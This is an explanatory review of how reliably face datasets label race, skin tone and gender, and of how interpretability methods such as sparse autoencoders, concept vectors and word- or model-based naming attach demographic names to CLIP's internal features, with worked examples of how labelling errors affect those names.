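Two datasets could each label race consistently and still define the same category differently. In 2021, Khan and Fu made the first attempt to measure this, using the face datasets FairFace, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW. The four had different annotators and photographs, so nobody could compare their labels directly. Khan and Fu instead trained a neural network on each dataset and treated it as a stand-in for that dataset's labeling rules. They then had all four networks classify the same faces as Black, White, Asian or South Asian.

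Every network scored lower on average on the other collections than on the one it was trained on, although two did slightly better on particular outside collections. The network trained on FairFace matched 86% of FairFace's labels on faces it hadn't seen, and an average of 81% of the other collections' labels. The network trained on BFW, which contains only 800 people, matched 90% and 72%.

Agreement among the four networks varied by group. Averaged over the datasets, Fleiss' kappa was 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for Asian, 0.645 for South Asian and 0.615 for White. The lowest single score was 0.44, for faces labelled White in FairFace.

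Khan and Fu tested whether the networks disagreed only because each had seen too few kinds of face. They split each collection into thirds and trained a network on each third. These networks had far less data, so they should have disagreed more if a shortage of faces were the problem. But three networks trained on the same collection usually agreed better with each other than the four trained on different collections did. On FairFace's faces, for instance, kappa averaged 0.596 for networks from the same collection and 0.549 for the four. The LAOFIW networks were an exception and agreed less than the four on all three of the other collections, perhaps because LAOFIW had the fewest training images.

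Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets follow conflicting rules about race. But the differences are small, averaging between 3% and 9%. Networks trained on parts of one dataset also learn from the same sort of photographs, which could make them agree for reasons unrelated to the labels. Better evidence for the conclusion is that, among people who appear in many pictures, the networks repeatedly disagreed about the same individuals, whereas random errors would have been spread across everyone.

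Khan and Fu also collected between 27 and 49 faces from each of eight ethnic groups. The networks agreed almost completely about Koreans (0.96) and Icelanders (0.94) but much less about Filipinos (0.47) and Baloch people from western South Asia (0.35). Agreement was 0.89 for Gambian faces and 0.58 for Ethiopian ones. Khan and Fu think the datasets agree so well about Black faces partly because the range of Black faces in them is narrow.

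The Baloch score is based on only 27 faces, chosen by hand from the web, so its exact value means little. Kappa is also hard to interpret when calculated for a single group. If every network called every Korean "Asian", chance agreement under the formula above would be 1 and kappa would be undefined. Khan and Fu mostly compare the scores with one another, which is the safest way to read them.

More recent studies with human raters have found the same problems. Two annotators for *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) sorted 648 images into seven race groups and reached a kappa of 0.654. They often disagreed over who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and over who was East Asian or Southeast Asian. The researchers had selected the images using a classifier's labels, which they say raised the agreement. Two raters for *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection* (2025) only had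 to decide whether someone was Black, and they reached a higher kappa of 0.89.

So the reliability of race labels depends on which groups are compared. The labels are fairly repeatable for comparing Black people with everyone else. Max Skew over FairFace's seven groups is less reliable because it measures the skew of the most over-represented group, which may be Latino or Middle Eastern, and those labels are less repeatable.

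### Skin tone, and who is looking

Some auditors now label skin tone instead of race, hoping for a more objective label. The workers in Garcia and colleagues' study agreed less on skin tone than on any other demographic attribute. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, six types that a dermatologist devised to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. Newer datasets, including FACET, use the Monk scale, ten shades that the sociologist Ellis Monk designed to cover a wider range of people.

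Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, tested the Monk scale on 1,515 photographs of 19 people in varied poses and lighting. Annotators in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana rated the photographs, with five annotators from each country for every image. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which suits scales where a near miss is better than a wild one. In its simplest form it is

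$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{people}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{people}}+\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

where the first variance is how much the people in the photographs really differ, and the second is how much ratings of the same person differ. Within each country the score for the 19 people was between 0.86 and 0.94. Poor lighting lowered it only a little.

Annotators in different countries nevertheless used the scale differently, by more than chance would explain. In a smaller test with professional photographers, for example, those in India mostly chose shades 3 to 5 for one person, Subject 14, and those in the United States chose 5 to 7. An auditor who divided the scale in the middle could put that person in the lighter group using one panel's ratings and in the darker group using the other's.

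Subject 14 was unusual, though. The photographers' ratings differed significantly on only three images. When Schumann and colleagues pooled the ratings from all five countries, the median was within one shade of Monk's own rating for 18 of the 19 people. They also found regional differences on 86,809 faces from Open Images, but with so many faces even a slight difference would be statistically significant. In their data, region shifts ratings, but usually by a small amount.

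*Skin Tone in the Wild* (Matias, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer measurement of annotator agreement on a larger group. One annotator rated 3,564 people on the Monk scale, and two others rated 1,000 of them again, 100 for each shade. The annotators chose the same shade 38.8% of the time and were within one shade 88% of the time, and the intraclass correlation for the same ratings was 0.939.

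The correlation is high partly because of which people were rated. With equal numbers at every shade from 1 to 10, the variance between people is about 8.25, so a correlation of 0.939 implies an error variance of roughly 0.54. If the same annotators took equal care rating a group spread evenly over shades 3 to 6, where most of FACET's labels fall, the variance between people would drop to 1.25 and the correlation to 1.25/(1.25 + 0.54), or about 0.70. A reliability score from one dataset therefore doesn't carry over to another with a different mix of shades.

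FACET allows for some of this uncertainty. Gustafson and colleagues asked each annotator to pick at least two neighbouring shades, and they published how often the three annotators chose each shade instead of forcing a single answer.

An annotator's race, as well as their region, may affect how they judge skin tone. *The Gendered Impacts of Perceived Skin Tone* (2026) recounts a study of interviews from the early 1990s in which White interviewers described African American respondents' skin as darker, and White respondents' skin as lighter, than African American interviewers did. These interviewers met people face to face, so the result may not apply to annotators who see a cropped photograph.

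Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Skin Deep*, looked for a similar effect in photographs. They asked 165 annotators in the United States to rate their own skin tone and other people's, and found no significant link between annotators' own skin tone and their ratings of others. This is weak evidence that background doesn't matter, because 78% of the annotators were White and few had dark skin. The study also differs from the interview study in that it tested the effect of annotators' skin tone, not their race.

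The design of the task did affect the ratings. Annotators agreed more about portraits than about medical photographs of skin without a whole face. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a face gives annotators more information, but also that it may lead them to guess the person's race and rate the skin accordingly. If so, the portrait ratings could be less valid despite the higher agreement. Annotators also generally gave narrower ranges when the scale ran from dark to light. Few papers give readers enough information to judge such effects. Only nine of the 50 computer-vision papers that Barrett and colleagues reviewed described how they labelled skin tone, analysed the uncertainty and reported how many people had each tone.

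### When everybody agrees

Gender labels are far more consistent in these tests than labels for age, race or skin tone, but FACET is a possible exception. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* reports that several models' predictions differed from FACET's gender labels for 10% to 13% of the people. After looking at examples, the researchers concluded that about 10% of the labels were probably wrong. This is plausible, since FACET's creators describe combining several annotators' opinions only for skin tone, so one annotator's mistake about gender could remain in the dataset. But the same assumptions about how men and women look may have influenced both the models and the researchers. An auditor who corrected FACET's labels to match CLIP's predictions would be evaluating CLIP partly against its own output.

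CelebA's "male" label, by contrast, is repeatable. The labelling company's staff worked in China, and a team from universities in the United States and Switzerland later agreed with nearly all their answers. This is good evidence that the label records how people of different backgrounds perceive these celebrities, who mostly appear in styled, well-lit pictures.

The label "male" is less objective than "eyeglasses", because anyone can check a picture for glasses but can't check it for a person's gender identity. *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators* (2024) nevertheless puts both in a group of attributes that aren't open to personal interpretation, with "young" in a middle group and "attractive" in the subjective one. This grouping is reasonable as a rough guide to how often annotators agree. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) is more careful. It treats "male" as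 a perceived category and draws no conclusions about the gender identity or biological sex of the people pictured.

Computer-generated faces clearly show how repeatability differs from validity. For *SynPAIN* (2025), two annotators judged the gender of faces in a synthetic dataset and agreed every time (kappa = 1.00). The faces weren't of real people, so they had no gender identity that the annotators could get right. The annotators could only agree on what a man or a woman usually looks like, and agreement about real photographs may reflect no more than that.

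## How does an internal feature get a demographic name?

CLIP's internal features are numbers that don't come with names like "female" or "elderly". To name a feature, an auditor has to match it to something that already has a name, such as a group of labelled photographs, a word, or another model's description of images. Human judgement enters at a different point in each case. Most of the audits discussed here begin by training a sparse autoencoder, because CLIP's own neurons are hard to name.

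### From neurons to units

Single neurons often respond to a mixture of unrelated things because a network seems to represent many more concepts than it has neurons. A neuron that responded to beards, tree bark and Gothic lettering, for example, would have no obvious name. A sparse autoencoder spreads the same information over many more units but is trained to keep only a few of them active for each image. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained one on CLIP's image embeddings.

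If *a* is the embedding of an image, the encoder multiplies it by a matrix and sets every negative result to zero:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_E^{\top}a)$$

Each entry of *z* is the activity of one unit. The decoder then tries to rebuild the embedding from these activities:

$$\hat a=W_D^{\top}z=\sum_c z_c\,p_c$$

Here *p<sub>c</sub>* is the direction in CLIP's embedding space that belongs to unit *c*. Training adjusts both matrices to make this quantity as small as possible:

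$$\mathcal L=\|\hat a-a\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_c z_c$$

The squared difference measures how badly the decoder rebuilt the embedding. The sparsity penalty, which is λ times the sum of the activities, pushes the autoencoder to describe each image with few units. Raising λ leaves fewer units active and usually worsens the reconstruction. The penalty also makes the autoencoder understate the activity of units that should be active, so many newer designs keep only the K most active units for each image and set the rest to zero. An and colleagues set K to 20.

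The units are easier to name than neurons, partly because a unit that is active on few images is more likely to respond to one thing those images share. Each unit also has its own direction in the space CLIP uses for both images and text, so an auditor can compare it with words.

Rao and colleagues showed people the images that activated each unit most strongly, and asked whether the images had something in common and whether the unit's name described it. People found the units more consistent than CLIP's own neurons, but some units still made no sense to them. The formula does not guarantee that a unit will match a concept people have a word for.

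No demographic label appears in the formula either, but someone still chooses the training images, the number of units and the strength of the penalty. The images can affect what the units respond to. When An and colleagues trained an autoencoder on CelebA, a unit they had selected as "female" also responded to hairstyle. Training on FairFace gave them units that responded mostly to demographic attributes.

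### Naming from labelled groups

DeBiasLens, An and colleagues' method, names units in CLIP's image encoder after FairFace's groups. For a group *g* with *S<sub>g</sub>* images, let *x<sub>ij</sub>* be the activity of unit *j* on image *i*. The method first lists the units that are active on at least 90% of the group's images:

$$E_g=\Big\{j:\ \sum_{i=1}^{S_g}\mathbf 1\big[x^{(g)}_{ij}\neq 0\big]\ \ge\ \lfloor 0.9\,S_g\rfloor\Big\}$$

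It then removes every unit that also meets this test for another group, and picks the remaining unit with the highest mean activity:

$$N_g=E_g\setminus\bigcup_{h\neq g}E_h,\qquad j_g^{*}=\arg\max_{j\in N_g}\ \frac{1}{S_g}\sum_{i=1}^{S_g}x^{(g)}_{ij}$$

Suppose the auditor has 1,000 images labelled "female" and 1,000 labelled "male". One unit is active on 920 of the women and 300 of the men, with a mean activity of 1.1 among the women. Another is active on 910 women and 890 men, with a mean of 1.5 among the women. Both qualify because they are above the cut-off of 900 for women and below it for men. Under the rule, the unit with the higher mean gets the name "female", even though it barely separates the groups. A unit active on 880 women and no men would not qualify. Such cases may be rare in practice. The images that most strongly activate An and colleagues' chosen units mostly show people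 from the expected group.

Unlike the autoencoder's training, this rule needs demographic labels, as An and colleagues acknowledge. FairFace's builders therefore decide which names are available, and their annotators decide whose images count towards the 90%, so disputed labels can change which units qualify. The cut-off is also a human choice, but it seems to matter less, since Max Skew stayed fairly stable when An and colleagues varied it, except with autoencoders trained on CelebA.

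One way to test a name is to switch the unit off and see whether the matching bias falls by more than it does when random units are off. An and colleagues set the chosen units to zero, rebuilt the embedding, and measured Max Skew on image searches:

| Bias measured (Max Skew) | Random units off | Gender units off | Age units off | Race units off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.106 | 0.105 | 0.092 | 0.113 |
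| Age | 0.901 | 0.899 | 0.727 | 0.878 |
| Race | 0.576 | 0.568 | 0.630 | 0.435 |

The age and race units pass this test. Switching off the age units cut age skew by 19% compared with random units, and switching off the race units cut race skew by 24%. Switching off the gender units barely changed gender skew, and switching off the age units reduced it more.

Unmodified CLIP had a gender skew of 0.188 in a related test, so most of the fall came from replacing CLIP's embedding with the autoencoder's imperfect copy. Using the copy also cut accuracy on an easy ten-class object test from 99.5% to 59.1%. For their main results, An and colleagues therefore blend 60% of the copy with 40% of the original embedding, which keeps accuracy at 97.5%. With that blend, gender skew was 0.141 when random units were turned off and 0.139 when the gender units were turned off. The improvement in occupation searches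 described earlier may therefore come more from the copying than from turning off the units named "female" and "male".

The gender units in CLIP's text encoder were more specific, and switching them off reduced gender skew while leaving age skew almost unchanged. In InternVL2, which answers questions in words, it seems to have made no difference whether the units switched off were named for gender or for age. With the rebuilt embedding at full strength, the model answered 87.87% of the gender questions and 48.51% of the age questions correctly in both cases. The identical scores may come from a copying error between tables. If they are correct, they don't support the distinction between the two kinds of unit.

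More than one name can also fit the same unit. Of 25 age units in the image encoder, An and colleagues found that 40% were skewed by gender. They point out that FairFace has equal numbers of men and women overall but not within each age band. When they switched off only the other 15 units, age skew was 5.3% higher and gender skew 0.6% higher than when they switched off all 25, so they conclude that the ten skewed units are age units. That is reasonable, but the label "60–69" would still mislead an auditor if the unit responded mainly to older men.

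### Naming with a classifier

An auditor can also start with a name and look for a direction that fits it. The auditor collects images labelled as showing a concept, together with counterexamples, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations. For activations *x*, the classifier computes

$$s(x)=v\cdot x+b$$

and predicts that the concept is present when the score is positive. The vector *v* is the concept vector. It points from the counterexamples towards the examples, and it doesn't have to line up with any single neuron or unit.

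Been Kim and colleagues popularised this approach in 2018 with a method called TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. TCAV asks whether a small step along the concept vector would raise the model's score for some class *k*, such as "nurse". If *f<sub>k</sub>* is that score and *X<sub>k</sub>* is the set of activations for images of the class, then

$$\text{TCAV}=\frac{\big|\{x\in X_k:\ \nabla f_k(x)\cdot v>0\}\big|}{|X_k|}$$

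A result of 0.9 for "female" would mean that a small step towards "female" raises the "nurse" score for nine in ten images of nurses.

People choose both the example images and the counterexamples, and the two choices matter equally. A classifier trained to separate pictures of women from pictures of landscapes may learn a direction for "person". One trained to separate women from men may learn hair length, make-up and anything else that distinguishes the two sets. Whichever images are used, the classifier will return a direction and the auditor will call it "female".

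A classifier trained on one label can also learn concepts correlated with it. In *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026) trained a linear classifier on CLIP embeddings to detect blond hair in CelebA, then compared its direction with the directions of named autoencoder units. The units that contributed most had names about blond hair, but several also contained "girl" or "woman". The classifier had apparently learned gender from labels that were only about hair, which fits earlier findings that the two are correlated in CelebA. A "female" concept vector trained on the same pictures could likewise learn blond hair.

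This way of checking a concept vector works only if the units have sensible names. When Kaushik and colleagues repeated the analysis with a standard sparse autoencoder, the leading names included "cactus" and "heron".

### Naming with words

Those names came from a rule that Rao and colleagues proposed, which needs no labelled photographs. They took the 20,000 most frequent English words, ran each through CLIP's text encoder *T*, and gave each unit the word whose embedding lay closest to the unit's direction:

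$$\text{name}(c)=\arg\max_{w\in\mathcal V}\ \cos\big(p_c,\,T(w)\big)$$

(The paper prints "arg min", but the text describes the closest word.) The reasoning is that *p<sub>c</sub>* is what the decoder would produce if unit *c* were the only one active. CLIP learned to place pictures near their captions, so if that direction stands for sunglasses, it should lie near the word "sunglasses". Many of the names fit. For example, the unit named "asleep" responded to sleeping animals of different species in several image collections.

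With this rule, the auditor's main decision is which words to include. Rao and colleagues found two units that were both named "bridge". When they added longer phrases to the vocabulary, the same units were named "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge". When they removed "bridge" instead, the units were named "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with famous bridges of those kinds. Similarly, a unit that responds to androgynous faces can't be named "androgynous" if that word isn't on the list. The rule will give it the nearest available word, which might be "boy" or "model".

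CLIP's training captions influence the names too. The text encoder learned word meanings from the same captions that gave the image encoder its stereotypes. If those captions often put "housewife" next to pictures of kitchens, a unit that responds to kitchens could get a name about women. An auditor would then report that the model uses the same unit to represent women and kitchens, even though the link comes partly from the naming tool.

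Rao and colleagues also compared their units with human labels in a collection of scenes. They used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items two sets share by the number of items in either. The named units scored 18.3%, while a simple CLIP search for each labelled attribute scored 22.0%. Neither figure is high, and since they don't concern people, an auditor can't use them to judge how reliable a name like "elderly" would be.

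"Cactus" and "heron" probably have a more technical explanation. Many units in a standard autoencoder respond only to pictures or only to text, even though CLIP places matching pictures and captions close together. The direction of a unit that responds only to pictures may not lie near any suitable word. Kaushik and colleagues therefore train on matching pairs and add a penalty that encourages a picture and its caption to use the same units. If *z* holds the units' activities for the picture and *w* their activities for the caption, the penalty is

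$$\mathcal L_{gs}(z,w)=\sum_i\sqrt{z_i^2+w_i^2}$$

If a picture activates one unit at strength 1 and its caption activates a different unit at strength 1, the penalty is 2. If both activate the same unit, the penalty is √2 (about 1.41), so training favours shared units. The method also blocks the same random units for both the picture and its caption during training. As a check, ordinary objects were classified by comparing the units that a picture and a class name activated. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a ten-class test, rose from 65.7% with the standard autoencoder to 84.2%, compared with 91.6% for CLIP's original embeddings. The method makes names more plausible, but it still gives each unit the nearest word.

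### Naming with another model's description

In *ConceptScope*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2025) used a second AI model, GPT-4o, to name the features. They trained an autoencoder with 32,768 units on CLIP's activations for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, then discarded units that were never strongly active or were active too often, leaving 3,103. For each remaining unit, they gave GPT-4o the five images that activated it most, darkening the parts where the unit was inactive, and asked for two or three words describing what the images shared. Naming every unit cost about $7.

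Choi and colleagues inspected the names and found them sensible. They also gave the same images to LLaVA-NeXT and measured how similar its descriptions were to GPT-4o's. The average cosine similarity was 0.754 using CLIP's text encoder and 0.862 using one from OpenAI. One of their example pairs, "vehicles" and "convertible cars", scored 0.76 and 0.88, slightly above both averages, though the second name is much more specific. If descriptions of people behaved similarly, "person" and "elderly woman" might count as fairly good agreement, even though the difference would matter a great deal in an audit of age or gender bias.

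This check covers only the five strongest images for each unit. If all five show older women wearing glasses, "elderly woman", "grandmother" and "glasses" all fit, and only counterexamples or images that activate the unit less strongly could show which name is right. The describing model also has to judge a stranger's age or gender from a picture, as FairFace's annotators did, and its prompt doesn't define either term.

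In a separate experiment, Choi and colleagues tested whether the units track labelled attributes. For each attribute in CelebA, they used training images to find the unit that best predicted the label, then tested that unit on other images. They measured accuracy with F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms and reach 1 for perfect prediction. They report an average of 0.81 for the units and 0.62 for captions from LLaVA-NeXT. This is good evidence that the autoencoder had found features related to CelebA's labels, even though it was trained on ImageNet. The experiment doesn't test GPT-4o's names, because the researchers used CelebA's labels to choose the units.

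### One audit from start to finish

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, audited a gender classifier without naming any unit "female" or "male". They first trained an autoencoder with 6,144 units on CLIP's embeddings of captioned web images. Each embedding is a list of 768 numbers.

Their autoencoder is hierarchical. A design that keeps a fixed number of units treats a plain picture of a ball like a crowded street, though the street probably needs more units. Zaigrajew and colleagues instead rebuild each embedding several times during training, first from the 64 most active units, then from larger and larger sets, up to all 6,144. The loss adds up the errors:

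$$\mathcal L=\sum_i \alpha_i\,\|x-\hat x_i\|_2^2$$

where *x̂<sub>i</sub>* is the reconstruction at level *i* and α<sub>i</sub> is its weight. The version they used for the audit gives the smallest sets the largest weights, which encourages the most active units to capture the broad content of an image. After training they let every unit with positive activity contribute. On average about 17% of the units are active for an ImageNet picture, or roughly 1,050 of them, so this autoencoder is much less sparse than DeBiasLens's.

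To name the units, they used the nearest-word rule with common single words from web captions. They also required a word's similarity to the unit to exceed 0.42 and to be at least twice the runner-up's, and each unit could keep only its best-matching word. One unit in a larger version of the autoencoder was closest to "hl", "hri" and "hig", with similarities of 0.45, 0.44 and 0.43. It responded to captions full of words beginning with "h", and the comparison with the runner-up rightly excluded it.

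Only 140 of the 6,144 units met every condition. The others may still be meaningful, because the vocabulary contains near-duplicates such as "blue", "blau" and "bleu", which can prevent any one word from matching a unit much better than the rest. The same may happen with demographic names. A unit that responded perfectly to women could be close to "woman", "women", "lady" and "female", and then no word would be twice as similar to it as the next.

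Several of these conditions came from human inspection. The autoencoder subtracts a constant vector from each embedding before encoding it, and the nearest-word rule was supposed to subtract the same vector from the word embeddings. When Zaigrajew and colleagues subtracted it, most similarities were around 0.1. They inspected the units by hand, decided that these scores were too low, and stopped subtracting the vector from the word embeddings, which raised the scores of good matches above 0.42. More than 95% of the words kept the same best-matching unit, so the change affected which names passed the threshold more than which units the words matched.

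Zaigrajew and colleagues next trained a simple classifier on CLIP's embeddings of CelebA faces, using the dataset's gender label. Its F1 score was about 0.99. They then chose six named units ("bearded", "blondes", "black", "hair", "glasses" and "ginger") and compared how active each was in faces classified as female and as male. "Bearded" and, to a smaller degree, "glasses" were more active in faces classified as male, and "blondes" in faces classified as female. The researchers checked these three names by looking at the CelebA images that activated each unit most.

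A correlation like this could arise even if the classifier didn't use the units' information, so the researchers also changed the units directly. They took a photograph of a woman, raised the activity of "bearded", decoded the result back into CLIP's space and ran the classifier again. Its prediction moved towards male. Raising "glasses" had the same effect, while raising "blondes" moved the prediction towards female. A photograph of a man gave the same pattern. The published interventions cover only these two photographs, so they show that the effect can happen but not how often it does.

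The findings also differ in how strongly they suggest bias. A classifier predicting CelebA's "male" label would make more mistakes if it ignored beards. Its use of glasses is more worrying because it could misclassify women who wear them. Both associations were found in a classifier trained on CelebA's labels, and CLIP may relate the same concepts differently when used for search.

The unit names in this audit are easy to check because they refer to visible things. Anyone can look at the images behind "glasses", and annotators rarely disagree about whether they show glasses. The gender information comes only from the classifier's training labels, so an auditor who doubts those labels can keep the unit's name and restate the result as "glasses push the prediction towards faces that annotators labelled male".

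### Target, context and bias

Zaigrajew and colleagues chose which units to compare with gender. ConceptScope automates that choice for any image dataset with class labels by sorting the units into three types. A *target* concept is essential for recognising a class, as a shell is for a sea turtle. A *context* concept appears with the class but isn't essential, and a *bias* concept is a context concept that appears unusually strongly. About 75% of ImageNet's leatherback sea turtle images are set on beaches and only 15% underwater, so "beach" is a bias concept.

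To separate targets from context, Choi and colleagues use the parts of the image where a unit is active. They hide those parts, then hide everything else, and see how each change affects CLIP's similarity score for the class name. If *P*(*y*|*x*) is the similarity between image *x* and class *y*, *x*<sub>−c</sub> is the image with concept *c* hidden, and *x*<sub>c</sub> is the image with only *c* visible, then

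$$N(c,y)=\underset{x\in X_y}{\text{mean}}\ \frac{P(y\mid x)}{P(y\mid x_{-c})},\qquad S(c,y)=\underset{x\in X_y}{\text{mean}}\ \frac{P(y\mid x_{c})}{P(y\mid x)},\qquad A=\frac{N+S}{2}$$

*N* measures how necessary the concept is, *S* how sufficient it is on its own, and *A* is the alignment score. Suppose a turtle photograph has a similarity of 0.28 to "sea turtle". Hiding the turtle lowers the similarity to 0.20, and showing only the turtle gives 0.27, so *N* is 1.40, *S* is 0.96 and *A* is 1.18. Hiding the beach gives 0.27 and showing only the beach gives 0.19, so *A* for the beach is 0.86. A concept counts as a target if its alignment score is at least the class average plus a chosen multiple of the standard deviation. In most of the datasets tested, a multiple of zero best separated targets from non-targets.

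For each remaining concept, ConceptScope averages the activity across the images of the class. It counts the concept as bias if that average is at least one standard deviation above the mean for all the context concepts in that class. ConceptScope applies this rule to each class separately, so if most photographs in every occupation showed men, a unit for men could count as a bias concept for every occupation. That would show the dataset's overall imbalance but not which occupations had a larger share of men than others.

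On a benchmark built from CelebA with a known bias, the ten images that ConceptScope ranked highest for each bias all contained the expected attribute. Two earlier methods did equally well, but they required training a classifier and studying its mistakes, whereas ConceptScope examines the dataset directly. Choi and colleagues criticise earlier work for requiring someone to decide in advance what counts as bias. Their method avoids that decision by using CLIP to determine what is essential to a class.

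CLIP's scores could be biased. To test this, Choi and colleagues pasted albatrosses onto ocean and forest backgrounds. CLIP matched "albatross" better with the ocean pictures (0.281 against 0.252), but both backgrounds still had alignment scores well below the bird's. They also repeated the sorting with three versions of CLIP, trained on different data, and the results agreed closely (average kappa 0.875).

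These checks are useful, but gender is harder to separate from an occupation than the ocean is from a bird. CLIP recognises female nurses much more readily than male ones. If hiding a woman's face weakens CLIP's match between the picture and "nurse", the alignment score for that face rises, and ConceptScope could classify it as target, which would exclude it from the search for bias. Different versions of CLIP would agree on that result if they had all learned the same stereotype from the web.

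ConceptScope's sorting doesn't use GPT-4o's descriptions, so a bad name can't change a concept's type. An auditor still needs the names to find the concepts that involve people. In ImageNet's "bridegroom" class, ConceptScope found a bias towards "East Asian cultural" contexts. That name could refer to clothes, decorations or the grooms' faces, and only the faces would make it a finding about perceived race. Maps of where the unit is active could help settle this, although they divide each picture into a grid of only 16 by 16 squares.

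## Do feature names inherit the disputes over labels?

Feature names do inherit the disputes over labels. Annotators' labels can change what an auditor calls a feature inside CLIP, and the audit's claims about people depend on that name. The labels can't change the feature itself, because CLIP's training ended before any auditor chose a probe dataset. The damage depends on the kind of labelling error. Random errors make a feature look less related to demographics than it is, while errors that follow a visible cue, such as hair length, can make the wrong feature look demographic.

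### One network, two sets of names

Feature names can change even when nobody disputes the labels. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) took a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene and named its features twice, using the same methods but a different probe dataset each time. The datasets were ADE20k, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103. Both have labels for objects and their parts.

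The single-neuron analysis used NetDissect, which scores how well a neuron matches a labelled object. The score is the overlap between the image area where the neuron is strongly active and the area showing the object, divided by the total area the two cover. The neuron takes the name of the highest-scoring object, provided the score is above 0.04. Of the 123 neurons that received a name from both ADE20k and Pascal, about half got very different names from the two datasets. Neuron 239, for example, was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

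The paper reports 60 such neurons in its main text and 69 in its supplement. The supplement's individual list does have 69 entries, 56% of the total. Some of the differences are mild ("car" and "bus", "sea" and "boat"), so a stricter reader could plausibly count only 60.

A neuron might respond to both pool tables and horses, in which case both names would be right. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked for this and found that only seven of the 69 neurons scored above 0.04 for both of their names. Differences in the datasets' wording weaken this check. For 13 of the 69 neurons, the Pascal name was "bus" or "airplane", and the ADE20k score for that word was always zero, presumably because ADE20k labels them "autobus" and "plane".

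Concept vectors changed too. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each of 32 concepts on ADE20k and another on Pascal, then compared the directions of each pair. The average cosine similarity was 0.078 in the main text, though the 32 values in the supplement average 0.0875. In the 512 dimensions of this network's last layer, two random directions usually have a cosine between −0.09 and 0.09. Yet both sets of vectors predicted their concepts well. Given one image with the concept and one without, the ADE20k vectors ranked the image with the concept higher 92% of the time on average, and the Pascal vectors 88%.

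Two vectors can represent the same concept even if they are nearly unrelated. Suppose two neurons are both active on every picture of a bed and on no other picture. One classifier could rely entirely on the first neuron and another entirely on the second. Both would find every bed, and the cosine between their vectors would be zero. But TCAV, which tests whether a small step along a concept vector raises a class score, could give different answers for the two vectors, because the network's later calculations may use only one of those neurons. Two auditors could then disagree about whether "bed" matters to the model even though both had excellent classifiers for beds.

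These results concern objects and surfaces. The 32 concepts included "person", whose cosine of 0.253 was the second highest, but no demographic groups. The experiment shows that a name can depend on which categories a dataset offers, but not how far a name like "elderly" would change between probe datasets. Attribute datasets offer very different categories. FairFace has race labels, while CelebA has none but labels black hair and straight hair. An auditor who named a unit "East Asian" using FairFace might well name it "black hair" using CelebA.

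The photographs in a probe dataset matter as well as the categories. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. To measure how much these images differed from the original training data, Ramaswamy and colleagues retrained the network's last layer on each probe dataset to reproduce the network's own predictions. The retrained version matched the original predictions for only 63.7% of Pascal's images and 75.7% of ADE20k's. In a similar test on a bird classifier, where the probe images resembled the training images, the match rate was 89.3%. The researchers recommend choosing a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data. This is difficult for auditors of CLIP, because they mostly have cropped faces and celebrity portraits, while CLIP learned from all sorts of web pictures.

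### Random errors shrink the gap

Now suppose that the probe dataset is suitable but some of its labels are wrong. An auditor compares a feature's average activity on images labelled as a group with its average activity on the other images, and names the feature after the group if the gap is large. Let μ₁ be the feature's average activity on people who really belong to the group and μ₀ its average on everyone else. A fraction *a* of the images labelled as the group really belong to it, and so does a fraction *b* of the images labelled otherwise. If annotators are no more likely to mislabel a person with high activity than one with low activity, the two averages the auditor sees are

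$$\bar x_{\text{group}}=a\mu_1+(1-a)\mu_0,\qquad \bar x_{\text{other}}=b\mu_1+(1-b)\mu_0$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{measured gap}=(a-b)\,(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

With *a* = 0.90 and *b* = 0.05, the auditor measures 85% of the true gap. If the feature averages 1.0 on women and 0.2 on everyone else, the true gap is 0.80, but the measured averages are 0.92 and 0.24, a gap of 0.68.

Random errors in the labels shrink every feature's gap by the same factor, so the feature with the largest gap still has the largest gap. The auditor needs about 1.4 times as many images (1/0.85²) to see the difference clearly, but will probably give the name to the same feature. The gap would reverse direction only if *b* were larger than *a*, which would mean the labels were worse than chance.

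The values of *a* and *b* depend on what the auditor means by the group. The same set of "female" labels could have an *a* of 0.99 for perceived gender and a lower value for self-identified gender, so the auditor has to define the group before anyone can say how wrong the labels are.

### Errors that follow a cue can widen it

The formula fails when errors are related to the feature. Take 1,000 women and 1,000 men, by whatever definition the auditor has chosen, and annotators who rely partly on hair length. They label a third of the short-haired women as men and half of the long-haired men as women:

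| | Women, long hair | Women, short hair | Men, long hair | Men, short hair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 700 | 300 | 100 | 900 |
| Labelled "female" | 700 | 200 | 50 | 0 |
| Labelled "male" | 0 | 100 | 50 | 900 |

Suppose a unit is active only on long hair. It is active on 70% of the women and 10% of the men, a gap of 60 percentage points. When the auditor groups people by label instead, the unit is active on 750 of the 950 people labelled "female" (78.9%) and 50 of the 1,050 labelled "male" (4.8%), which widens the gap to 74 points. The labels are about as accurate as in the previous example (*a* is 0.947 and *b* is 0.095), but random errors at the same rates would have narrowed the gap to 51 points.

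The gap for a unit that followed gender perfectly would fall from 100 points to 85. That unit would still come first, but its lead over the hair unit would drop from 40 points to 11. If the annotators went by hair alone, the hair unit would have a gap of 100 points and the gender unit only 62.5, and the auditor would name the hair unit "female". Collecting more images labelled the same way wouldn't help.

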